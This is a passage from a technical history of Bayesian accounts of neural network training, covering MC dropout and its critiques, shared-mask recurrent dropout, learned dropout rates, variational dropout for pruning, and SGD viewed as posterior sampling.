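MC dropout had the best average log probability on all ten datasets, and its squared error was clearly worse than a competitor's only on the yacht dataset. These results were impressive for a method that required little beyond an ordinary dropout network.

It's less clear how much the dropout contributed. When Gal and Ghahramani set the dropout probability to zero on the Boston data, the error rose only from 2.97 to 3.07, and the log probability fell from −2.46 to −2.59. An ordinary network with a tuned noise level therefore nearly matched probabilistic backpropagation, a purpose-built Bayesian method that scored 3.01 and −2.57. Adding dropout reduced the error by 0.10, about half the standard error of 0.19. The dropout rates were also tiny, at 0.05 and 0.005.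 In a layer of 50 units, a rate of 0.005 switches off one unit every four forward passes on average. The dropout networks trained for ten times as many passes through the data as probabilistic backpropagation, to roughly match its running time.

The reinforcement learning test used a simulated agent that moves around a flat world, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. Such agents usually explore by epsilon-greedy search, mostly taking the action that looks best and sometimes acting at random. MC dropout let the agent use Thompson sampling instead, which draws one possible model from the posterior and acts as if it were true. The agent did this by drawing one dropout mask per action. After an initial period of random moves, it passed an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while the epsilon-greedy agent took 175. But the Thompson sampling agent stopped improving after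 about 1,000 batches, because it was still making random moves when the epsilon-greedy agent had stopped exploring.

The size of the spread was also hard to interpret. On a series of atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements, a network with one common type of unit became more uncertain as it extrapolated further from the data, while the uncertainty of a network with another type stayed bounded. Gal and Ghahramani wrote that the dropout model is not calibrated. A standard deviation of 5 might be unusually large for one network and unusually small for another, so they suggested comparing it with the values on the training set. This was a big concession, because better calibration was the main practical promise of Bayesian averaging.

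### The spread doesn't shrink with more data

In 2016 the reinforcement learning researcher Ian Osband objected that a posterior should narrow as data accumulate, and the dropout distribution does not.

For a single weight with $m=1$ that dropout keeps with probability 0.5, each draw is either 0 or 1, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, however many examples $N$ the network is trained on. If we instead observe the weight directly $N$ times with noise of variance 1, starting from a flat prior, the exact posterior has variance $1/N$.

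| $N$ | Dropout variance | Exact posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

The two agree only at $N=4$. With less data dropout is overconfident, and with more data it is far too uncertain.

A real network can reduce the spread of its output by combining small contributions from many units. If 100 units contribute 0.02 each and dropout keeps each one independently with probability 0.5, the output has mean 1 and variance 0.01. The spread then depends on how many units contribute, which still doesn't measure the amount of evidence.

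Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) stated the objection as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Duplicating every example in the dataset doesn't change the distribution from dropout training, so an agent that relies on it gets the same uncertainty estimate whether it has seen the data once or a thousand times. They admitted that the lemma is somewhat contrived. It also holds the weight decay coefficient fixed, whereas the Bayesian derivation would halve it when the data double. Halving it changes the trained weights a little, but the dropout rate stays where the user set it.

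This matters most for exploration, since an agent should stop experimenting once it has learned enough. The plateau in Gal and Ghahramani's own experiment looks like an instance of the problem. In 2017, Gal and two colleagues proposed addressing it by learning the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues accepted that this improves the approximation in the limit of large datasets, but noted that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how large the error is relative to exact inference.

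### An undefined objective

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) raised a more technical objection in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, pointing out that the KL divergence in the derivation is undefined. The KL divergence compares the densities of two distributions at the same points. That comparison isn't possible here because the dropout distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of points, and a Gaussian prior gives any finite set zero probability.

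Gal and Ghahramani had dealt with this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian, which makes the divergence finite, though it still goes to infinity as the Gaussians narrow. Gal's thesis instead restricted both distributions to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that the two fixes agree. In both cases the term that goes to infinity doesn't depend on the weights, so one can subtract it, and what remains has the same gradient as the loss people were already using.

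So nobody had to change any code. But the repaired quantity is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence, and tuning the prior by maximising it may favour priors that suit the crude approximation. Hron and colleagues suggested that this may be why users of MC dropout had to set the prior by trying values on validation data. MacKay had taken the prior seriously mainly to avoid that search, so this version of the Bayesian account lost one of its most useful features.

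### Peaks that come from the masks

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the many peaks Gal and Ghahramani had described in their approximate posterior are an artefact, although they look like an advantage over methods that cover only one peak. If dropout can remove $k$ weights independently, there are $2^k$ peaks, each of which is the trained weight vector with some entries set to zero. The number and arrangement of the peaks are the same whatever the data look like.

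They demonstrated this on a curve made of 10 fixed bumps with unknown heights, where the exact posterior is a Gaussian with a single peak. MC dropout approximated it with 1,024 separate points. None of these was the true model, so the true model got a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a simple approximation with an independent Gaussian for each weight.

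The zero-probability criterion is harsh, because any finite set of samples would fail it, including a run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The fixed arrangement of the points is a more serious problem, because a sampler that runs for longer reaches new points determined by the data, while more dropout passes only revisit the same 1,024.

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggested that dropout changes the model by adding a prior that favours weights of zero, then draws its masks from that prior without learning anything about them from the data. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) had already developed a similar idea. Multiplying a Gaussian weight by random noise is the same as giving it a Gaussian prior whose width is random. Noise on a hidden unit ties together the prior widths of all that unit's weights, much as automatic relevance determination does. On this account, the noise is part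 of the prior rather than an approximation to the posterior, and the dropout loss is a lower bound on a MAP objective.

### A rival account: dropout trains one deterministic network

Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the Bounds of Dropout*, also arrived at MAP estimation, and drew a conclusion that undercuts MC dropout. They note that dropout training averages the log probability over masks. Suppose the correct word has probability 0.1 under one mask and 0.4 under another. The average of the logs corresponds to the geometric mean, 0.2, while the Bayesian prediction is the arithmetic mean, 0.25. The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so the dropout objective gives a lower bound on how well the Bayesian average fits.

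The dropout training objective is a lower bound for the model that averages predictions over masks. It is also a lower bound for a model that predicts with a rescaled geometric mean, and for a range of models in between. These models share the same trained weights and differ only in how they make predictions, so we can't tell from training which of them we have trained. Melis and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the tightest bound. The bound gets tighter as predictions under different masks become more similar, and it is exact when there are no masks. They therefore argued that the training objective best fits the ordinary single pass with dropout off, and that calling this pass a fast approximation to the average over masks is misleading.

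This depends on the single pass staying close to the average prediction, which isn't guaranteed, so they tested it. They gradually lowered the dropout rate while evaluating a trained network on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text for testing language models. The loss on the training text fell steadily from 2.878 with full dropout to 2.731 with none.

On new data, the single pass did best on MNIST, but averaging over masks did better on language. Melis and colleagues traced this advantage to rare words. Averaging flattens the predicted probabilities, which makes predictions slightly worse for common words and much better for words that would otherwise get almost no probability.

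If flattening is all that averaging does, a much cheaper tool should do the same job. A classifier turns its scores $a_c$ into probabilities through

$$p_c=\frac{e^{a_c/\theta}}{\sum_{c'}e^{a_{c'}/\theta}},$$

where the temperature $\theta$ is normally 1 and a higher value gives flatter probabilities. Melis and colleagues chose $\theta$ on validation data, without retraining the networks. The table gives perplexity on test text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between (lower is better). WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

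| How the network predicts | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 58.6 | 65.9 |
| Single pass, tuned temperature | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| MC dropout at the training rate | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| MC dropout at 0.8 of the training rate | 55.3 | 63.7 |

Tuning one number gained 2.6 points on the Penn Treebank and 1.4 on WikiText-2, compared with 3.3 and 2.2 for the best averaged variant. It also beat MC dropout at the training rate on both datasets. The variational derivation implies using the training rate, since the approximate posterior has the dropout rate used in training. The best averaged variant used a lower rate, which Melis and colleagues picked by validation.

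I would not extend this result to every use of MC dropout.

Perplexity measures the average quality of the probabilities. A temperature softens every prediction by the same rule, so it can't flag one unfamiliar input among many familiar ones, while the spread of predictions across dropout masks at least varies with the input. For language modelling, though, most of the benefit that people might have credited to a posterior came from flatter probabilities.

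### Where dropout is used now

MC dropout became popular in applied fields where errors have serious consequences and researchers already had networks with dropout in them. Le Folgoc and colleagues, who work on medical imaging, described it in 2021 as a mainstream "free lunch" method in their field, and wrote their paper to warn against it. It remained attractive despite the objections because a user only has to leave dropout on and run the network several times. The Bayesian account did change practice here. Researchers had already averaged predictions over dropout masks, but Gal and Ghahramani gave them a reason to look at the spread of those predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

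Dropout has largely disappeared from the pretraining of large language models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes how the usual rate fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, while the LLaMA developers reported no dropout. Modern pretraining typically goes through the data only once, so the model has little chance to overfit.

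Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps in that setting by pretraining BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. They compared training without dropout to training with dropout rates of up to 0.3, and also tried dropout in only the first 35% of training. The models trained without any dropout had lower loss on held-out text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, but only marginally better on a test of logical inference between sentences.

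The Bayesian account deserves little credit for the fall in dropout rates towards zero on huge datasets. A Bayesian could have predicted the fall, because a true posterior narrows as data accumulate. But in Gal and Ghahramani's version the user chooses the rate, so nothing in it implies that the rate should fall, and the same prediction follows from the ordinary explanation that dropout reduces overfitting, which is less of a problem with more data.

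Layer dropout, a relative of dropout, may be coming back for a different reason, which is to save computation. It skips whole layers of a network at random during training. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,400 training experiments on language models with 271 million to 8.2 billion weights. In an early comparison, skipping layers at a rate of 0.1 raised the validation loss by about 3%. When they skipped later layers more often and reduced the skipping as training went on, they matched or improved on the loss of ordinary training while saving up to 25% of the computation. The trained models also tolerate missing layers, which made text generation up to 1.5 times faster. Elhoushi and colleagues argue for layer dropout entirely on grounds of efficiency.

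## 2015 to 2019: new forms of dropout derived from the Bayesian account

Researchers had been using trial and error to answer questions about dropout, such as where in a network to use it and how high to set the rate. If dropout training is variational inference, the answers should follow from the mathematics of variational inference. From 2015 to 2017, researchers used the Bayesian account to answer both questions. Their work on the rate also led to a method for deleting most of a network's weights.

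### One mask for a whole sequence

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state $h_t$ from each step to the next:

$$h_t=g\big(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}\big).$$

A recurrent network uses the same matrices $W$ and $U$ at every step. Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which have a memory cell that can hold information over many steps. These networks overfit quickly, but dropout on the recurrent connections, those in $U$, made them perform worse. The usual explanation was that the noise builds up over a long sequence. If a unit preserves information by passing it to itself, and dropout keeps the unit with probability 0.5 at each step, the information survives 20 steps with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. Practitioners therefore used dropout only on the network's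 inputs and outputs.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, used their variational account to derive a different rule. In that account, the loss on each training example is estimated from a single random draw of the weights. For a recurrent network, each training example is a whole sequence, and the same $W$ and $U$ apply at every step. If the draw sets part of $U$ to zero, that part is zero at every step. So the network should use one mask for the entire sequence and draw a new one for the next. In the example above, half of the units now keep their information for all 20 steps, and the other half are absent throughout.

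The same argument applies to the table of word vectors. Dropping a word's vector removes every occurrence of that word, so "the dog and the cat" can lose both copies of "the" but never just one. Gal and Ghahramani noted that the older view of dropout, as an average over many networks, does not imply shared masks, so they would have to be added by hand.

They tested the rule on the Penn Treebank, the news text that Melis and colleagues later used to compare ways of predicting with dropout. With about 890,000 words, it is small enough for overfitting to be a serious problem. The table shows test perplexity for LSTMs with two layers of 1,500 units.

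| Use of dropout | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| None, with training stopped early | 127.4 |
| Inputs and outputs only, new mask at each step (earlier best) | 78.4 |
| Shared masks throughout, single pass | 75.2 |
| Shared masks throughout, average of 1,000 passes | 73.4 |

The last result was the best reported for a single model on this benchmark, but 1.8 of the 5 points came from averaging over masks at test time. Gal and Ghahramani had also tuned the weight decay, which the earlier work had set to zero, and added dropout on the word vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared masks.

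Taesup Moon and three colleagues in speech recognition proposed a shared-mask method in parallel, in December 2015. Their motive was practical, and Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019) describe it in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* as preserving the network's long-term memory. The method masks the LSTM's memory cell rather than its weights. It did badly when Gal and Ghahramani tried it on the Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 118.7, which fell to 86.0 when they added dropout on the word vectors. Moon and colleagues had designed it for speech, where there are no word vectors to overfit.

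### The retest

Melis and colleagues challenged both the theory and the size of the gain. They showed that using a new mask at every time step is also variational inference, if one treats the weights at each step as a separate random draw with its own prior. The KL term then becomes a sum of identical terms, one per step, and still amounts to weight decay.

This changes the model, so it doesn't refute the original derivation. Under the new prior, the weights at step 5 are independent of the weights at step 6, which is an odd assumption for a network that is supposed to apply the same rule at every step. But changing the prior does show that shared masks follow from a modelling choice and not from variational inference itself.

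For the experiments, Melis and colleagues tuned both versions extensively.

| Network | Shared masks | New mask at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 10 million weights | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| 4 layers, 24 million weights | 56.0 | 56.9 |

Shared masks still did better, but only by about one point of test perplexity. Melis and colleagues put the advantage in Gal and Ghahramani's results at about 15 points. That figure comes from a side experiment on a smaller network, in which Gal and Ghahramani reduced the learning rate less than usual during training so that they could isolate the effect of dropout. Gal and Ghahramani's main comparison showed a gap of only 5 points. Melis and colleagues also found that dropout on the word vectors did not improve results if the network already used dropout on its inputs.

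Merity and colleagues used Gal and Ghahramani's method in AWD-LSTM, a 2017 model that set records on language benchmarks. For the recurrent connections, AWD-LSTM drops individual weights instead of whole units, but it still uses one mask per sequence. In 2019, Labach and colleagues described Gal and Ghahramani's method as one of the most widespread ways to regularise recurrent networks. The method fell out of use in language modelling as transformers, which have no recurrent connections, replaced recurrent networks.

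### Learning the dropout rate

In Gal and Ghahramani's basic account the user sets the dropout rate, so the spread of the predictions doesn't shrink properly as data accumulate. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) showed how to learn the rate during training. The method starts from Gaussian dropout, which multiplies values in the network by random noise with mean 1 and variance $\nu$ instead of switching units off. When $\nu=(1-r)/r$, this acts much like ordinary dropout that keeps each unit with probability $r$, so a dropout rate of 0.5 corresponds to $\nu=1$.

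In their simplest version, each weight has its own noise:

$$w=m\,(1+\sqrt{\nu}\,\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The approximate posterior for the weight is then a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $\nu m^2$. Gaussian dropout by itself does not penalize the size of $m$, so the variational bound can match it only if the KL term does not depend on $m$. Kingma and colleagues proved that only the log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to $1/|w|$, has this property. Under this prior, every order of magnitude is equally likely, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10. They noted that the prior suits the way computers store numbers, but they found it by working backwards from the algorithm.

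Once there is a bound, gradient descent can adjust $\nu$ along with the weights. Noise makes the fit to the data worse, so the likelihood term pushes $\nu$ down. The KL term pushes it up, since doubling a small $\nu$ improves the bound by about 0.35 per weight. The noise therefore grows where it does little harm to the fit. Each layer, unit or even weight can have its own learned $\nu$.

On MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the learned rates did at least as well as fixed ones at every network size. The advantage was largest for small networks, where the standard rates caused underfitting and the learned rates were much lower. The best results came from dividing the KL term by 3, which the derivation doesn't justify. Kingma and colleagues also had to cap $\nu$ at 1, because training got stuck when the noise was larger.

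Their paper also introduced a faster way to sample. Many random weights feed into each unit, but only their combined effect matters, so the method draws the unit's total input directly. One pass through the data took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when drawing separate weights for every example.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, wrote that Kingma and colleagues' method underperforms in practice, and returned to dropout that switches units on and off. The KL term for this kind of dropout has a part that depends only on the rate, which one can ignore as long as the rate is fixed. For a layer with $K$ input units and $n$ training examples, it adds the following to the average loss:

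$$-\frac{K}{n}H(r),\qquad H(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r).$$

$H$ is largest at $r=0.5$, so this term pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5. The pull weakens as the dataset grows. With 1,000 units, the factor $K/n$ is 1 for 1,000 examples and 0.001 for a million. The rate should therefore fall as data accumulate. Gal and colleagues meant this to answer Osband's objection that the dropout distribution never narrows, and they thank Osband for discussions that led to the work.

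An obstacle remained, because a mask of zeros and ones jumps as the rate changes and gives no useful gradient. Gal and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation called the Concrete distribution. One draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets

$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(10\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right).$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $r=0.8$, a draw of $u=0.5$ gives a value within 0.00001 of 1, and $u=0.1$ gives about 0.0003. Most draws give a value close to 0 or 1, but $\tilde z$ changes smoothly with $r$, so gradient descent can adjust the rate.

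Learned dropout rates mostly performed about as well as hand-tuned ones. Both gave 98.6% accuracy on MNIST. For a network that labels each pixel of a road scene, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 65.8% without dropout, 67.2% with a hand-tuned rate and 67.4% with a learned one, with both dropout results averaged over masks. The learned rates also gave better calibration on this task. On nine small regression datasets, the average ranks for log probability were nearly tied, at 2.44 for learned rates and 2.56 for hand-tuned ones, and the learned version needed an extra step to fit the noise level. The main benefit was avoiding a search over rates, which Gal and colleagues estimated could save weeks for a large vision model.

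The rates did fall with more data, though sometimes slowly. In a network with three layers of 1,024 units, tested on noisy points from a straight line, they started near 0.5 with 10 points and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On MNIST they reached zero in the first two layers. Gal and colleagues counted this result as evidence for the variational account because practitioners already used less dropout in early layers, which makes it an explanation of a known habit rather than a new prediction. In the road-scene network, the learned pattern of rates differed from the one an earlier manual search had found for a similar network.

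Learned rates did not become standard for large language models, whose developers kept setting the rate by hand.

### Removing weights with noise

Kingma and colleagues had capped the noise $\nu$ because large values made training unstable. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the cap and gave every weight its own $\nu$. They wanted to see what happens as $\nu$ goes to infinity, which corresponds to a dropout rate of 100%.

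A weight with mean $m$ has noise of variance $\nu m^2$. If $\nu$ grows while $m$ stays the same, the weight becomes so random that it ruins the network's predictions. Training can avoid this by shrinking $m$ fast enough that $\nu m^2$ also goes to zero. The KL term pushes $\nu$ up for every weight, and only the need to fit the data keeps it down. If a weight does little to help fit the data, both its mean and its noise shrink to zero, and one can delete the weight.

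To make this work, Molchanov and colleagues wrote the weight as $w=m+\delta\varepsilon$ and trained $\delta$ directly, with $\nu=\delta^2/m^2$. This leaves the distribution of the weight unchanged but removes a large random factor from the gradient with respect to $m$. They also replaced the earlier approximation to the KL term, which was accurate only for $\nu\le 1$.

After training, they deleted every weight with $\log\nu$ above 3, which corresponds to a dropout rate of about 95%. This criterion depends on both the size of a weight and how precisely the data determine it. They would keep a weight of 0.05 with $\delta=0.005$, which has $\nu=0.01$, but delete a larger weight of 0.2 with $\delta=1$, which has $\nu=25$. The result resembles MacKay and Neal's automatic relevance determination, applied to single weights instead of whole inputs.

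On MNIST, the method removed all but one in 280 weights from a small convolutional network, and the error was 0.75%, compared with 0.80% for the original. The best earlier method in the comparison had kept one in 200, with an error of 0.97%. A larger network for CIFAR-10 kept one weight in 48 with no loss of accuracy. Training from random starting weights often removed too many weights before the network had learned anything, so Molchanov and colleagues usually started the larger networks from weights already trained in the ordinary way.

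They also trained networks on images with random labels, which can be fitted only by memorising individual examples. Networks with ordinary dropout memorised the labels. The new method deleted every weight, so the network made the same prediction for every image. The method could keep a memorised solution if training began from one, but that solution scored worse on the variational objective than the network with no weights. Ideally, a Bayesian Occam factor would penalise memorisation in this way.

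### A posterior that doesn't exist

The Occam explanation doesn't hold, however. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) proved that the log-uniform prior generally doesn't lead to a valid posterior.

The prior gives the same mass to the range from 0.001 to 0.01, the range from 0.0001 to 0.001, and so on toward zero, so its total mass is infinite. Data can sometimes make the total finite by ruling out most of these ranges. But the data usually still have positive likelihood when one weight of a network is exactly zero, and almost the same likelihood when that weight is tiny. Each of the infinitely many ranges near zero therefore keeps about the same positive mass after the update, and no constant can scale the total to 1.

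Cutting the prior off at very small and very large values makes the posterior valid, but the posterior then depends on the cut-offs. In their longer paper, Hron and colleagues worked through a model with one weight and one observation. As the cut-offs move outwards, its posterior mean can tend to zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how quickly each cut-off moves.

The method therefore has no posterior to approximate, and its noise levels don't measure uncertainty in the usual sense. Hron and colleagues reinterpreted the training objective as ordinary maximum likelihood with a penalty. They showed that the penalty depends only on $m^2/\delta^2$ and always falls as this ratio falls, which explains without Bayes' rule why the method deletes weights. They compared the penalty to the lasso, a standard non-Bayesian penalty that also sets weights to zero. On this view, the user can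 freely rescale the penalty, as Kingma and colleagues had done by dividing it by 3. Hron and colleagues still judged the Bayesian account "arguably successful" as a way to extend dropout.

### Against simple pruning

The proof did not establish whether the method was the best way to prune. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared the method with magnitude pruning, which gradually deletes the smallest weights during training. The researchers ran more than 4,000 experiments on two much larger models, a transformer that translates English into German and the image classifier ResNet-50.

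On the transformer, magnitude pruning did better whenever the methods removed 80% or more of the weights. On ResNet-50, variational dropout was initially as good or better, and it kept accuracy above 70% with less than 4% of the weights. The unpruned network scored 76.69%.

Gale and colleagues then looked at where each method had removed weights. Their magnitude pruning took the same fraction from every layer, while variational dropout had learned to remove fewer from the first and last layers, which previous work had identified as especially important. They adjusted magnitude pruning by hand to do the same, leaving the first layer intact and removing only 80% of the last layer's weights, and trained for 1.5 times as long. Magnitude pruning then performed better than variational dropout at all but the highest levels of sparsity, and its accuracy was 76.52% with 80% of the weights removed.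 *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that variational dropout still performed better above 95% sparsity.

Variational dropout also required more computation than magnitude pruning. Before the extra training, ResNet-50 took 9.75 hours on 32 processors with variational dropout and 12.5 hours on 8 with magnitude pruning, so variational dropout used about three times as much processor time. It also needed more than twice the memory because every weight has its own noise level.

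Practitioners have stayed with simpler scores. Papers on pruning large language models in 2025 most often used two methods from 2023, SparseGPT and Wanda, as baselines, and these probably remain the usual starting points in 2026. Both prune a trained network. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT uses second derivatives to choose which weights to delete and how to adjust the rest, so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. The Laplace approximation also uses second derivatives, but SparseGPT has no prior and does not approximate a posterior.

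### How much credit the Bayesian account deserves

Moon and colleagues' work shows that engineers could arrive at shared masks for recurrent dropout without Bayes' rule. Melis and colleagues came close to removing the Bayesian ingredient by keeping the dropout and changing only the masks, and most of the performance remained. The advantage of shared masks survived careful tuning, but it was small. In 2016, Semeniuta and colleagues found another way to use new masks at each step, by dropping only the new information entering the memory cell and leaving its stored contents intact. The Bayesian account probably mattered most by giving Gal and Ghahramani a reason to try dropout where earlier experiments had failed.

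The Bayesian account mattered more for learning the dropout rate. Noise almost always worsens the fit to the training data, so gradient descent on the ordinary loss would turn dropout off. The variational bound adds a term that counteracts this and weakens at a definite rate as data accumulate. Ba and Frey had already adapted the dropout rate in 2013, using a second network to set each unit's dropout probability. Learned rates were barely more accurate than well-tuned fixed rates, so their main benefits were less tuning and, in the road-scene test, better calibration.

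Pruning by size is older than variational dropout, and researchers were using second derivatives to prune networks by 1989. But nobody seems to have derived Molchanov and colleagues' criterion in another way, and the log-uniform prior, the trainable noise and the removal of the cap, which led to it, all came from the Bayesian account. The proof by Hron and colleagues means that a posterior can't explain why the criterion works. Its main advantage on ResNet-50 was that it spared the right layers, and a two-line rule with longer training achieved most of the same benefit.

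## 2016 to 2019: gradient noise as posterior sampling

Practitioners used small batches in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because they require less computation per step, and tolerated the resulting noise. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that networks trained with large batches, and therefore with less noise, often did worse on new data, so the noise seemed to be useful. Some Bayesian samplers also follow a gradient and add noise, which gave Bayesians a possible explanation.

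### Adding noise on purpose

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, had built such a sampler for datasets too large for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They took an ordinary gradient step on a batch of $B$ examples out of $n$ and added Gaussian noise:

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(w)+\frac{n}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Big)+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon I).$$

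Without $\xi$, the update is SGD moving towards the MAP estimate. If the gradient used all the data, the update would be a step of Langevin dynamics, a process from physics. The gradient moves the weights towards the peak of the posterior, and the noise moves them away. When the noise has variance $\epsilon$ and the steps are small, these effects balance so that the weights are samples from the posterior.

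The batch also introduces noise, which could upset this balance. The variance of this batch noise at each step is $\epsilon^2V/4$, where $V$ is the variance of the gradient estimate. It shrinks with the square of $\epsilon$, while the variance of the deliberately added noise shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. With $V=100$, the added noise has 4 times the variance of the batch noise at $\epsilon=0.01$ and 400 times at $\epsilon=0.0001$. Welling and Teh therefore reduced $\epsilon$ during training, so the algorithm starts out as an optimiser and gradually turns into a sampler.

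However, small steps explore the posterior slowly. Welling and Teh estimated that crossing it takes on the order of $n/B$ steps, or about one full pass through the data, and called the method "not a silver bullet". They tested it on small models, such as a logistic regression with 123 inputs.

### Where ordinary descent settles

This method was Bayesian from the start, but it raised a question about ordinary SGD, which already has noise from its batches. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, studied what happens if one adds no noise and never reduces the learning rate. The weights approach a minimum and then bounce around it forever. In the long run their positions follow a fixed distribution, the stationary distribution. A longer version, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017),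 derives this distribution from four assumptions:

1. The gradient from a batch is the true gradient plus Gaussian noise with covariance $C/B$. This is plausible because the batch gradient is an average over many examples.
2. The matrix $C$ is the same throughout the region where the weights bounce around.
3. The steps are small enough to treat training as a continuous process, described by a stochastic differential equation.
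4. In that region the loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

The calculation is short for a single weight. Let the average loss per example be $\tfrac12hw^2$, with the minimum at zero, and let the gradient for one example have variance $c$. Each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2c/B$. Once the process has settled, the variance $v$ of the weight is the same before and after a step:

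$$v=(1-\eta h)^2v+\frac{\eta^2c}{B}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v\approx\frac{\eta c}{2hB}.$$

The posterior depends on the loss summed over all $n$ examples, so its variance is $1/(nh)$. The stationary variance of SGD's iterates equals this when $\eta=2B/(nc)$. With one weight and this learning rate, ordinary SGD samples from the posterior.

A network has many weights, and a single learning rate has to serve them all. For $k$ weights, Mandt and colleagues showed that the stationary distribution is a Gaussian, and that the rate that brings it closest to the posterior in KL divergence is

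$$\eta^*=\frac{2B}{n}\cdot\frac{k}{\mathrm{tr}(C)},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ is the sum of the noise variances over all the weights. This sets the overall size of the distribution but not its shape. Suppose there are two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the noise variances equal the curvatures, as they do in large datasets when the model is correct. The posterior variances are $0.01/n$ and $1/n$. SGD at the best rate has a variance of about $0.02/n$ in both directions, which is twice too large in the steep direction and 50 times too small in the flat one. The flat direction is the one the data say least about, so this is where a user most needs the uncertainty to be right.

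Replacing the learning rate with a matrix proportional to the inverse of $C$ corrects the shape and, under the four assumptions, makes the samples exact. Mandt and colleagues tested both versions on linear and logistic regressions with 3 to 11 inputs. The table shows the KL divergence from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, so lower is better.

| Method | Wine quality | Skin detection | Protein structure |
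|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best single learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, full matrix of rates | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Welling and Teh's sampler | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

The full-matrix version did very well, but for a deep network this matrix is as unmanageable as the one in the Laplace approximation. Plain SGD was far from the posterior on two of the three datasets, even though the models fitted to them were much simpler than any network. The fourth assumption is also doubtful for deep networks, whose loss is usually almost flat in many directions.

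### The best batch size

Mandt and colleagues described a single minimum, but the loss of a deep network has many. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) asked which minima the noise leads to and why they generalise well.

Their answer to the second part was MacKay's evidence, whose Occam factor favours broad minima. Many researchers already suspected that broad minima generalise better, but Laurent Dinh and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that breadth depends on the units of the weights. Rescaling the weights can make any minimum look sharp without changing the network's function. The evidence avoids this problem because it depends on the ratio of the loss's curvature to the strength of the prior. A change of units that multiplies the curvature by 100 also multiplies the strength of the prior by 100, so the ratio stays the same.

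For the first part, Smith and Le returned to Langevin dynamics. A sampler spends time around each minimum in proportion to the posterior probability there, which is that minimum's share of the evidence. Suppose a narrow minimum has a total loss 1 lower than a broad one, so its peak is $e\approx2.7$ times as high, but it is only a tenth as wide. The narrow minimum then holds about 0.27 times as much probability as the broad one, so the sampler spends 79% of its time around the broad one. An optimiser without noise could easily end up in the narrow one.

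With too little noise, SGD may stay in a sharp minimum, and with too much it can't settle into a good one. Smith and Le therefore expected an optimal amount in between. They measured the noise by the noise scale,

$$g=\eta\Big(\frac nB-1\Big)\approx\frac{\eta n}{B}.$$

If the best noise scale is fixed, the best batch size is proportional to both the learning rate and the dataset size. Momentum, which carries a fraction $m$ of each update into the next, divides the noise scale by $1-m$, so the best batch size should also be proportional to $1/(1-m)$. Mandt and colleagues' formula for $\eta^*$ implies the same proportions, though they used it to match a posterior rather than to improve test accuracy.

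Langevin noise is equally strong in all directions, while batch noise is stronger in some directions and changes as the weights move. Smith and Le acknowledged this gap in the argument and relied on Keskar and colleagues' experiments as evidence that batch noise has a similar effect.

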